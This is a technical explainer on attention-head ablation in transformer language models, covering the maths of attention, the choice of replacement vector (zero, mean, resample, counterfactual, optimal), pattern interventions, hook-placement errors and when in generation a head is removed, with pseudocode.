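# Ablating attention heads during text generation: methods, and how to interpret sudden failures

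## Attention heads and how a model writes text

Attention head ablation is a method for studying language models, the programs behind chatbots and other systems that write text. An attention head is a small component that carries information from earlier words of a text to later ones, and a model usually has hundreds of them. In ablation, also called knockout, researchers replace the output of one or more heads while the model is running, to remove their usual contribution, and look at what goes wrong. Ablation does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, so the heads work again as soon as the researchers stop intervening.

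Head ablation began with two 2019 papers. Michel, Levy and Neubig, in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, masked heads in a translation model and in BERT, a model trained to fill in blanked-out words. Voita, Talbot and colleagues, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned heads from translation models. Both groups found that they could remove many heads with little loss in performance. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how researchers then used ablation to test whether a head causes a behaviour or its attention pattern merely accompanies it.

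### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, whose heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, often called an MLP, which processes each position separately. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

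Each block adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, and the running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it a communication channel, because the stream does no processing and the layers interact only by writing into it and reading from it. Whatever a layer adds stays there for all later layers, unless one of them writes something that cancels it. So if researchers remove a head's contribution in layer 5, every later layer reads a different sum.

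After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model uses the final position because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final one has access to the whole text.

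### What one head computes

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters a layer. (Current models rescale this vector first; the formulas here leave that step out.) In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lightly simplified, head $h$ has three matrices that turn the stream into a query, a key and a value:

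$$q_i = x_i W_Q^h, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K^h, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V^h$$

The query belongs to the current position. The head compares it with the key of every position up to and including the current one by taking a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the width of the head, and applies softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

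The number $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ places on position $j$. If three positions have scores of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The weights always add up to 1, so position $i$ has to place weight on some position even when no earlier token is useful.

The head then takes the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by its part of the output projection, the matrix that maps the heads' results back into the residual stream:

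$$\text{head}_h(i) = \Big( \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j \Big) W_O^h$$

A head's queries and keys determine where it gets information, and its values and output projection determine what information it moves and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable, so a picture of the head's attention weights shows where the information comes from but not what the head moves.

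A layer with $H$ heads adds all their outputs together, and then adds the total to the stream:

$$\text{Attn}(i) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{head}_h(i), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \text{Attn}(i)$$

Most software joins the heads' weighted sums end to end and multiplies the resulting vector by one large output matrix, because that runs faster than computing the sum above head by head. The two methods give exactly the same result, since the large matrix splits into one block per head.

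Ablation depends on that sum because each head supplies its own term, which researchers can delete or replace without changing the layer's other heads. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses the same decomposition on five recent models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with between 128 and 1,152 candidate heads each. Models of this kind may use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. The decomposition still holds if researchers intervene on a head's own weighted sum of values, but changing the shared keys or values would affect several heads at once.

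The heads are independent only within their layer. Ferrando and colleagues show that the final logits are also a sum that includes one direct contribution from each head. Removing a head deletes this contribution but also changes the input to every later block, so the measured damage combines the two effects.

### Generating a text

A model writes text by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next token, picking a token and appending it to the text. Sampling draws the token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after some adjustment, so two runs of the same unmodified model on the same prompt can differ. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it gives the same text each time, apart from the effects of small numerical differences between machines. This makes it convenient for comparing an intact model with an ablated one.

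The generation loop has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores the keys and values for every position at each layer in the KV cache. This pass also produces the first new token (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *PrefillShare*). In each decode pass, the model takes only the newest token as input, computes its query, key and value in each head, compares the query with all the cached keys, and appends the new key and value to the cache. A 500-token prompt with a 200-token answer therefore takes one prefill pass and 199 decode passes. Decoding continues until the model produces an end-of-sequence token or the text reaches the maximum length (*HiKV*, 2026).

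In ordinary use, the model never revises a cached entry. A token's keys and values reflect the state of the network when it processed that token, and hundreds of later steps may read them.

### Fixed text and free-running text

A model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The product soon becomes tiny, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn it into a sum. For a prompt $X$ and a continuation $y_1, \dots, y_T$:

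$$\log P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid X) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})$$

Each term is the log-probability of one token. It is 0 for a token that the model predicts with certainty and falls without limit as the probability shrinks. Averaging the terms, flipping the sign and exponentiating gives perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big( -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid X, y_{<t}) \Big)$$

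A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to four successive tokens, the perplexity is about 2.8. If an ablation lowers only the first probability to 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 13.4. In a text of a thousand tokens, the same drop on one token would barely change the perplexity.

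These formulas need a text fixed in advance. Scoring such a text token by token is called teacher forcing. *Professor Forcing* (2016) traces the term to Williams and Zipser in 1989, who used it for a way of training recurrent networks, an older kind of sequence model. The context always comes from the true text, so even if an ablated model predicts token 40 badly, it gets the correct token 40 before it predicts token 41.

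In free-running generation, errors are not corrected this way. The model continues from its own output, so a wrong token enters both the text and the KV cache. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) proposed sometimes feeding the model its own tokens during training to reduce the mismatch between training and generation. *Professor Forcing* found that a recurrent network's internal states in free-running mode leave the region they occupy under teacher forcing.

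Newer work measures the gap in current models. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) took 1,000 examples with responses of more than 100 tokens and summed, over all steps, the divergence between a student model's predictions and those of the teacher model it had been trained to imitate. The total differed depending on whether the student continued from the true text or from its own, and the difference grew with length. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a related measure: it takes the error a student accumulates when generating freely, subtracts the error expected if every step had a perfect context, and reports the excess as a percentage.

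None of these works tested ablated models. An ablated model is likely to make more mistakes per step, so the gap should matter at least as much there. At a minimum, a modest rise in perplexity on fixed text does not guarantee that the model can still write a page.

### The induction head

The best-known example of a head with an identifiable function is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) illustrates this with a text that begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An induction head raises the probability of "sat", then of each word in "on the mat".

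In the simplest version, two heads in different layers do this together. At the position of "sat", a previous-token head in the earlier layer adds a trace of the preceding token, "cat", to the residual stream. When the model reaches the second "cat", the query of the induction head in the later layer matches keys that carry the trace "preceded by cat", so the key at "sat" receives most of the attention weight. The value at that position carries the identity of "sat", and the output projection writes it into the residual stream in a form that raises the logit for "sat". The model writes "sat", and the same steps then lead to "on".

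Researchers could therefore break this copying without touching the induction head, by removing the previous-token head during prefill. The cached key at "sat" would then lack information about the preceding token, so the induction head would have nothing to match.

To find induction heads, researchers feed a model random tokens and then repeat the sequence. Nothing in ordinary language helps to predict random tokens, so the second copy is predictable only by looking back at the first. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses $N = 1{,}000$ common tokens, presented twice, and gives each head the score

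$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{p=1}^{N-1} a_{N+p,\;p+1}$$

Here $p$ counts positions within one copy, so the score is the average weight that a position in the second copy places on the token right after its own earlier occurrence. A head that always put all its weight on that token would score 1. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011. Models usually have more than one such head. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters, with a threshold of 0.3 and a total length of 128 tokens.

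The score measures only where a head attends, so Olsson and colleagues also require that the head's output raise the logit of the token it attends to. Both tests identify heads by their behavior on random sequences, but they report that the same heads seem to take part in more abstract kinds of pattern completion on real text. The induction head is still the field's standard worked example. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it as a case study in three chapters of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models.

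### The basic experiment

To test what a head contributes, researchers run the intact model on an input, run it again on the same input with that head's output replaced, and compare the results. Testing every head individually takes one ablated run per head for each input.

Kadir and colleagues offer a clean case. Their prompt contains a short record with a website's domain name and its IP address, followed by a question that asks for one of the two. The model only has to copy the answer from its context. With $y^*$ for the first token of the correct answer and $O_h$ for the head's weighted sum of values, the effect of removing head $h$ is

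$$\Delta(h) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[ \log p(y^* \mid x) - \log p(y^* \mid x;\, O_h \leftarrow 0) \big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts. If removing the head cuts the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.3, that prompt contributes $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Here the replacement is a vector of zeros, one of several possible choices.

A drop in copying performance alone could mean that the head is needed for any answer. So they ran the same ablation on three control tasks, such as an arithmetic question with no record in the prompt, and kept only heads whose removal hurt copying more than the controls on average. Further filters left between one and nine heads per model.

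The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, because several heads may do the same job. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of its models together. Copying never disappeared, and the ablation removed from 3.6% to 63.7% of what the models gained from the repetition.

Both of these tests measure predictions of known tokens. When the model writes freely, we instead compare the texts it writes with and without the head. Both runs have the same context until the texts first differ, so the comparison isolates the effect of removing the head only up to that token. After that, each run continues from its own text, and a difference at token 200 may come from the missing head at that step or from a wrong word at token 12.

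## What replaces a removed head

Researchers who remove a head must replace its output with another vector, because every later layer reads the whole residual stream and needs a number in each coordinate. The model's later behavior depends on that vector as well as on the loss of the head. Kadir and colleagues used zeros in their copying experiment, but other replacements can lead to very different conclusions about the same head.

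### Five replacements

As before, $O_h(x)$ is head $h$'s weighted sum of values on prompt $x$, before the output projection. The head produces one such vector at each position, and researchers usually replace all of them.

Zero ablation deletes the head's term from the layer's sum:

$$O_h(x) \leftarrow 0$$

It needs no reference data, and it shows how the model performs when the head writes nothing.

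Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference dataset $D$:

$$O_h(x) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[O_h(x')\big]$$

The head now writes the same vector for every prompt. If performance does not drop, the model did not need the head's output to depend on this particular prompt, though it may still need the head's usual output.

Resample ablation uses the head's output on another prompt, drawn at random:

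$$O_h(x) \leftarrow O_h(x'), \qquad x' \sim D$$

An output taken from another prompt is a vector the head actually writes, unlike an average, but it carries information about the wrong prompt. The result shows how much the model depends on the head's output matching the prompt.

In counterfactual ablation, researchers choose the other prompt deliberately. They define a function $\pi$ that changes one relevant detail of the prompt and leaves the rest alone:

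$$O_h(x) \leftarrow O_h(\pi(x))$$

If $\pi$ changes only the names in a sentence, the result shows whether the head carries information about the names. The method works only where researchers can construct such pairs of prompts, which normally must have the same token at all but a few positions.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a fifth method, optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant vector does the least harm:

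$$O_h(x) \leftarrow a^*, \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x;\, O_h \leftarrow a) \big) \Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, measures how far the ablated model's next-token probabilities $q$ are from the intact model's probabilities $p$. It is 0 when the two agree. Li and Janson estimate $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean, because no formula gives it directly. The result estimates the best the model could do without any information from the head.

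No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do better than $a^*$. Let $g(a)$ be the expected divergence when the replacement is $a$. If researchers draw $a$ at random without regard to the prompt, as in resampling, the expected divergence is the average of $g(a)$ over the draws, which cannot be lower than the minimum, $g(a^*)$. Zero and mean ablation use one fixed $a$, so their expected divergence is also at least $g(a^*)$. This bound does not apply to counterfactual ablation, because its replacement depends on the prompt. The altered prompt shares most of its tokens with the original, so the head's output may still contain useful information.

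Li and Janson use this result to separate two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of the head's information about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or can create a combination of internal values that never occurred in training.

Their example is a model that relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without the component's information, the model should give each label a probability of 0.5, which gives a divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. But if researchers insert the component's output from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label, and the divergence is infinite. The model has lost the same information in both cases. On this account, any damage beyond what optimal ablation causes is spoofing.

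### The average and the deviation

The difference between zero and mean ablation is easiest to see if we split a head's output in two, as Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, do in a study of models trained to reason step by step:

$$O_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

A head's output on prompt $x$ is its average output $\mu_h$ plus a deviation $\delta_h(x)$. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_h(x)$.

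Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and prompts come in two equally common kinds, A and B. A head writes $(4, 1)$ on A and $(4, -1)$ on B, so its average output is $(4, 0)$ and its deviation from that average is $(0, 1)$ on A and $(0, -1)$ on B. Only the second coordinate differs between A and B. The first is always 4, so it carries no information about the prompt, but later layers have always had it in their input.

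Now suppose that the rest of the model has written $(0, 2)$ on both kinds of prompt. Before a later layer reads the stream, it normalises it. Li and Janson write this step as dividing the vector by its length, which leaves out some details of real models but is enough here. For prompt A:

| Replacement | Head's output | Stream | Stream after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1) | (4, 3) | (0.80, 0.60) |
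| Mean | (4, 0) | (4, 2) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| Resample, drawn from B | (4, −1) | (4, 1) | (0.97, 0.24) |
| Zero | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.00, 1.00) |

In the intact model, the second normalised coordinate is 0.60 on A and 0.24 on B. Mean ablation puts it in between, at 0.45, so it no longer distinguishes the two kinds of prompt for a later layer. Resampling from B gives exactly the value for B, so the later layer processes A as it would B. Zero ablation gives 1.00, far outside the range the layer has received before.

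The direction of the change is also misleading. On prompt A the head adds 1 to the second coordinate, yet zeroing the head raises that coordinate after normalisation, from 0.60 to 1.00. Removing the large first coordinate shortens the vector, so dividing by its length enlarges everything that remains, including what other heads have written. This rescaling can also offset part of an ablation's damage. In a real model, one head usually supplies a much smaller share of the stream, so zeroing it would usually have a less extreme effect.

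MLPs are also sensitive to a head's average output. Olsson and colleagues point out that ablating a head may shift an MLP's inputs enough to "break" some of its neurons, even if the head has no meaningful role in the behaviour being studied. A neuron that normally switches on when its input passes a threshold might then stay on all the time or never switch on.

Mean ablation, like zero ablation, can produce states that do not occur in the unmodified model. In the example, the head never writes $(4, 0)$ on any prompt. Li and Janson argue that a model's components depend so closely on one another that nearly any change to one of them creates a new combination. The important question is whether the later layers handle that combination sensibly.

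A model could learn to handle zeros if it were trained with dropout applied to whole heads. Developers sometimes use dropout to set randomly chosen components to zero during training, and applying it to heads would teach the later layers to treat a zero as "no information". Li and Janson warn that this would also tend to spread each task over many components, making it harder to find out what each one does. Retraining would also produce a different model from the one researchers wanted to study.

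### How far the methods disagree

Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They used GPT-2 small and ablated each of its 144 heads and 12 MLPs one at a time. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in the prompt with other random names.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) | Average effect (divergence) |
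|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% | 0.0296 |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% | 0.0035 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the components identically by importance, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Optimal ablation agrees most with counterfactual ablation, and zero ablation agrees least. Researchers who rank components by zeroing them one at a time would therefore follow up a rather different set than those who use counterfactual ablation.

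The effect sizes differ even more than the rankings. For the median component, optimal ablation has 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, so a well-chosen constant avoids almost nine-tenths of the damage. That constant contains no information about the individual prompt, so most of the damage from zeroing a typical component comes from something other than losing that information.

Resample ablation ranks the components about as well as mean ablation does, but its average effect is larger, close to that of zero ablation. This is consistent with spoofing, since a real output from another prompt can mislead the model in a way that an average does not.

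These numbers come from only one task and one small model. Counterfactual ablation is a sensible yardstick because it changes so little else, but it isn't a definitive measure of which components matter, and it tests only for information about the names. Its effect is close to that of optimal ablation for the median component but more than eight times as large on average, so a minority of components must account for most of the gap between the averages.

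Li and Janson also left every component's output unchanged at the first position. That position holds the same padding token for every prompt, and heads may attend to it when no other token stands out. Zeroing a head at every position, including the first, is therefore a harsher test than theirs.

An experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, shows how the choice of replacement can reverse a conclusion about a single head. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12. This auxiliary network expresses each vector as a combination of 100 "features" from a dictionary of 16,384. One feature responded strongly when a token occurred for the second time, as in the sequences that researchers use to find induction heads. The researcher then ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time, on 2,000 such sequences, to find which ones drove the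 feature.

Head 3 appeared to drive the feature by itself only when its output was replaced with zero. Zeroing it cut the feature's activation by 57%, far more than zeroing any other head for which the researcher gives figures. Replacing the output with its mean raised the activation by 7%, and no head in the layer changed the activation by more than about 14% under mean ablation.

The two methods sometimes agree. In the same experiment, a second feature, which responded to tokens inside parallel or repeated phrasing, fell by about 30% when the researcher ablated head 6 with either method. If removing only the deviation from the head's average output does as much damage as removing the whole output, the average contributes little, and the case for a real connection between head 6 and that feature is much stronger.

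For head 3, the split between average and deviation suggests that both results could hold. The head's average output may support the first feature, while its response to the individual prompt does not. Alternatively, the mean may have preserved the relevant signal. The researcher averaged over sequences that all contain a repeated token, so if the head writes much the same signal at every repetition, part of that signal would survive in the mean. Averaging over ordinary text as well would help decide between these explanations. The experiment covered one layer of one model, measured effect sizes in a single run, and did not include resample ablation.

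### Removing heads completely in open-ended tasks

Mean ablation thus depends on a good reference dataset, which is hard to find when the model writes long texts. Park and colleagues wanted to know which heads a reasoning model needs to solve mathematics problems. These problems vary in length and content, and the model's answers pass through different phases, from setting up equations to checking a result, so it isn't obvious which other texts to average over at token 3,000 of an answer.

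A pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the reasoning of a larger one, compared ablating two sets of five heads, replacing their outputs with a separate mean for each position. One set came from heads that seemed to have become active through the reasoning training, and the other from heads that were already active in the original model. Ablating either set reduced the score on competition problems from about 60 to about 50.

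Park and colleagues chose zero ablation for their main experiments because mean ablation hardly separated the two sets. They argue that zero ablation suits the simpler question of how turning these heads off completely affects the model's performance. A head's average output is part of its contribution, so a test of complete removal should remove that too. They say that a large effect is evidence only that a head is necessary under complete removal, and is not a faithful estimate of its role in the mechanism.

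This argument is a reasonable defence of zero ablation, but the pilot is weaker support for it. A method is not more accurate just because it produces bigger differences between groups. The two sets of heads may have been about equally important, in which case mean ablation gave the right answer.

The main experiments also show the drawback of this choice. On the same competition problems, zeroing the reasoning heads of the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score from 66.2 to 59.0, and zeroing the original model's heads lowered it to 53.0. Zeroing a third set, which Park and colleagues identified with trivia questions, lowered the score to 0 on all four of their benchmarks. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the corresponding set lowered the score on the competition problems only slightly, from 81.9 to 79.5.

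The smaller model scored zero on everything with those heads off, so it cannot work in that state. It may have needed information that the heads were carrying, or only their usual constant output. Mean ablation of the same heads might have helped to distinguish the two, but the pilot covered only the other two sets.

The remaining methods have similar problems with open-ended text. Resample ablation requires lining up the positions of two texts of different lengths. Li and Janson tried several ways of doing this even for short prompts, and settled on cutting the longer text or padding the shorter one at the start. A counterfactual pair that matches token for token at first stops matching once the model writes different words for the two prompts.

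A single constant for all positions avoids these problems. Li and Janson use one learned vector per component, everywhere except at the first position, when they search for small sets of components that are sufficient for a task. The same approach could work during generation, but researchers would have to learn the constant on texts like those the model will write, because a constant learned on twenty-token prompts may not be optimal in the middle of a long derivation.

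### Changing the attention pattern

All of these methods replace the head's output. Researchers can also intervene one step earlier, on the attention weights, to separate which tokens a head attends to from the information it takes from them.

The simplest variant is uniform attention. It gives every available position the same weight:

$$a_{ij} \leftarrow \frac{1}{i} \quad \text{for all } j \le i$$

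The head then takes a plain average of the values at all positions up to $i$. In the earlier example with weights of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, each weight would become 0.333. The head still carries information from the text, but it no longer favours some positions over others. If a behaviour survives this change, it did not depend on where the head attends.

Uniform attention leaves a head active, and can make some heads write much more to the residual stream than they normally do. Many heads place most of their weight on an attention sink, a token (usually the first) from which they take little content, so they normally write very little. Under uniform attention, such a head would start adding an average of the whole text to the residual stream. Any damage might therefore come from this addition rather than from losing what the head normally contributes.

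Researchers can also test an explanation of a head by imposing the attention pattern it predicts. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports such a test on two-layer models without MLPs, in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. His group replaced the attention pattern of a previous-token head with an exact one, in which every token attends only to the token before it. This recovered 99% of the difference in loss between the ablated and the intact model, so "attends to the previous token" is a nearly complete description of the head's pattern.

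The replacement pattern for the induction head attended to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, and otherwise to the first token. This recovered about 65%. Allowing the head to match two preceding tokens as well raised this to about 75%. A quarter was still missing, so the standard description does not fully capture the attention pattern of even this well-understood kind of head.

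Olsson and colleagues themselves use a variant called pattern-preserving ablation, which leaves the attention patterns of the later heads as they were. It takes two runs:

1. Run the intact model on the text and save the attention weights of every head. Discard the predictions.
2. Run the model again on the same text with the chosen head's output set to zero, and force all heads to use the saved weights.

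In an ordinary ablation, the missing output changes the queries, keys and values of later heads. In the second run, the attention weights are already fixed, so the ablation can affect later heads only through their values. In a model without MLPs, apart from the rescaling in the normalisation step, this amounts to subtracting from the logits every term that passes through the ablated head. This equivalence doesn't hold in a model with MLPs, because they are not linear.

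Keeping the saved attention patterns during an ablation can hide a head's main function. Ordinary ablation of a previous-token head can break copying because the induction head no longer attends to the right position. With the saved patterns, the induction head still attends there and copies the right token. Comparing the two methods can therefore show whether a head matters because it affects where later heads attend.

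Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used both methods and reported similar results. They zeroed individual heads in small models and measured how well each model's word probabilities predicted human reading times. Few heads are likely to affect such a broad measure mainly by changing what one later head does, so the two methods may not agree for copying or other behaviours that depend on a chain of heads.

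In free-running generation, the saved attention weights no longer match the text once the ablated model generates a token that differs from the original. To get new weights, researchers would have to run the intact model on the ablated model's text at every step, which roughly doubles the computation. They would then be studying a hybrid in which the intact model supplies attention weights to the ablated one.

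### Removing the head that was meant

Even zero ablation is easy to get wrong in code. Researchers usually implement it with a hook, a function that runs at a chosen point in the model and can read or change the values there. To remove a head, the hook must zero that head's slice of the joined weighted sums before the output projection.

After the projection there are no such slices, because each coordinate contains contributions from all the heads. The output still has the same length in a model like GPT-2, so the same code will run without an error. Suppose a layer has two heads, each one number wide. Head 1 produces 3, which the projection turns into $(3, 3)$, and head 2 produces 1, which it turns into $(1, -1)$. The layer's output is the sum, $(4, 2)$. Correctly removing head 1 leaves $(1, -1)$. Setting the first coordinate of the output to zero gives $(0, 2)$, which doesn't match the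 output with either head removed.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing program and measured its effect. The task was to complete a repeated sequence of four words. Huang ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, using the code with and without the mistake, and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell.

The two sets of results were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and none of the five heads that seemed most important under the faulty method were among the top five under the correct one. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the same model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five heads again did not overlap. Huang tested only these two models, but the error comes from the structure of the attention block and would affect any model that joins its heads in this way.

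Nothing in the faulty results would have given the error away. The faulty hook does change the model's predictions, and it produces a ranking of heads like any other. Huang therefore recommends checking the hook directly, with a test that it zeroes exactly the requested slice of the projection's input, leaves every other number there unchanged, and has no effect once removed. (Huang also compared the selected heads with matched controls, to find out whether their effect exceeds that of arbitrary damage.)

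Placing the hook before the projection also restricts the other replacements to directions in which the head can write. A head that is 64 numbers wide can write to only a 64-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional residual stream. An optimal constant learned in the full stream could include directions outside that subspace. Li and Janson avoid this by replacing the weighted sum before the projection.

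The word "head" is also ambiguous in models with grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys and values. A layer might have 32 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so that query heads 0 to 3 use set 0, heads 4 to 7 use set 1, and so on. "Head 5" could then mean query head 5, which uses set 1, or set 5 of the keys and values, which is used by query heads 20 to 23.

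The place of the intervention determines how many heads it affects:

- Setting one query head's weighted sum to zero removes that head alone.
- Setting a shared set of values to zero removes all four heads that use it, because every weighted sum of zeros is zero.
- Setting a shared set of keys to zero removes none of them. All attention scores become 0, the softmax turns equal scores into equal weights, and the four heads switch to uniform attention.
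- Setting one head's query to zero has this last effect on that head only.

These cases assume that the software makes the change after the model adds any constants to the queries, keys or values, and just before it computes the attention scores or the weighted sums.

Two teams could therefore both report that they had "ablated head 5" of the same model when one had removed four times as many heads as the other. Comparison with older models is also harder, because every head in GPT-2 has its own keys and values, so the distinction does not arise. To make an ablation reproducible, researchers need to report the layer, the query head's number, the exact point of the intervention and the positions at which they replaced the output.

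## When the head is removed, and for how long

Researchers can remove a head while the model processes the prompt, while it generates the answer, or during a single forward pass in the middle of a sentence. A head that looks essential on one of these schedules can look useless on another.

A schedule can be described exactly by numbering the passes, with prefill as pass 0. Decode pass $s$ takes in new token $s$ and produces token $s+1$, so removing a head in pass 40 can change token 41 at the earliest.

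| Schedule | Passes without the head | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | All | The model needs the head for reading, writing or both |
| Prefill only | 0 | It needs what the head writes at the prompt's positions |
| Decode only | 1 to the end | It needs the head while writing, even after reading the prompt normally |
| From a chosen token onward | $s$ to the end | It still needs the head, despite everything the head has already contributed |
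| One step | $s$ | It needs the head for the next token, or the gap leaves lasting damage |
| Burst | $s$ to $s+k-1$ | It cannot recover from a short interruption |

Most ablation studies remove the head during both prefill and decoding, so their results cannot show when the head mattered. Running prefill-only and decode-only ablations as well narrows this down.

Prefill produces the first new token, so a decode-only ablation never affects that token and has no effect on a one-token answer. Kadir and colleagues scored the first token of the copied answer, so a decode-only version of their experiment would have found zero effect for every head. One remedy is to hold back the last prompt token and process it in a separate pass with the ablation switched on.

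For schedules that start later, researchers also have to choose when to remove the head. They might pick a meaningful event, such as the start of an equation or of a repetition, or a random position. This choice especially affects one-step results. *CateKV* (2026) shows two kinds of head in LongChat-7B on a Wikipedia passage: some attend to the same few tokens in prefill and at every decode step, while others shift their attention from step to step. A shifting head might matter for one token and not for the next, so a single trial would be weak evidence of its importance.

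### Implementing a schedule

The following pseudocode removes one head from pass `start` up to, but not including, pass `stop`. It uses greedy decoding and a KV cache.

```
step = 0                  # 0 is prefill; each decode pass adds 1
log  = []

def hook(z):              # z: joined weighted sums, before the output projection
    if start <= step < stop:
        z = copy(z)
        z[:, :, head*width : (head+1)*width] = 0
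        log.append((step, number_of_positions(z)))
    return z

attach(hook, layer)
cache, text, new = empty, prompt, prompt
repeat:
    logits, cache = model(new, cache)
    token = argmax(logits[last_position])
    text  = text + token
    if token is end_of_sequence or text is too long: stop repeating
    new, step = token, step + 1
detach(hook)

# check, for any start of 1 or more
assert log == [(s, 1) for s from start to min(stop - 1, step)]
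```

Setting `start = 0` and `stop = 1` ablates the head during prefill only, and setting `start = 1` with no upper limit ablates it during decode only. The log shows that the hook acted in the intended passes and that each of those passes processed a single position.

A comparison with the intact run provides three more checks:

- New tokens 1 to `start` should be the same in both runs.
- Everything the model cached before pass `start` should be the same in every layer.
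- In pass `start` itself, the new keys and values should match in all layers up to and including the ablated one, and normally differ in the layers above it.

The last check works because a layer computes its keys and values before its heads add anything to the residual stream. If the ablated layer's own keys have changed, the hook is in the wrong place or was turned on too early.

Starting an ablation partway through an answer requires caching. Without a cache, the software reprocesses the whole text at every step, so a hook that turns on at pass 100 also removes the head from the processing of the prompt and the first 99 new tokens. The researcher would wrongly believe that the ablation had left those earlier positions intact. The mistake would be visible in the hook's log as a position count greater than one.

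Hooks of this kind can implement all of these schedules. Struniawski (2026), in *Breakdown of Autoregressive Multi-Step Reasoning Under Concentrated vs. Diffuse Attention Head Dropout*, used them with Hugging Face Transformers, a standard library for running open models. The hook runs during both prefill and decode, so the researcher's own code has to control when the head is removed. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DECODESHARE*, logged their hook calls to confirm that they had never modified a pass longer than one token. This check works for ordinary prompts, but counting passes is safer because some software splits a long prompt into pieces, and the last piece may be a single token.

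### What the head has already contributed

When an ablation starts mid-generation, the cache still holds keys and values that later layers computed using the head's earlier output, and the model continues to attend to them. If generation continues normally, the result shows only that the model does not need the head from that point on.

The previous-token head that supports copying stores information at each position about the token before it. If researchers remove this head from pass 100 onward, earlier positions keep that information, and an induction head can still use it to continue any phrase from the prompt or from the first 99 new tokens. Copying should fail only for phrases that first appear after the removal. A test in which the model repeats part of its prompt would therefore show no damage, even though the copying depends on the removed head.

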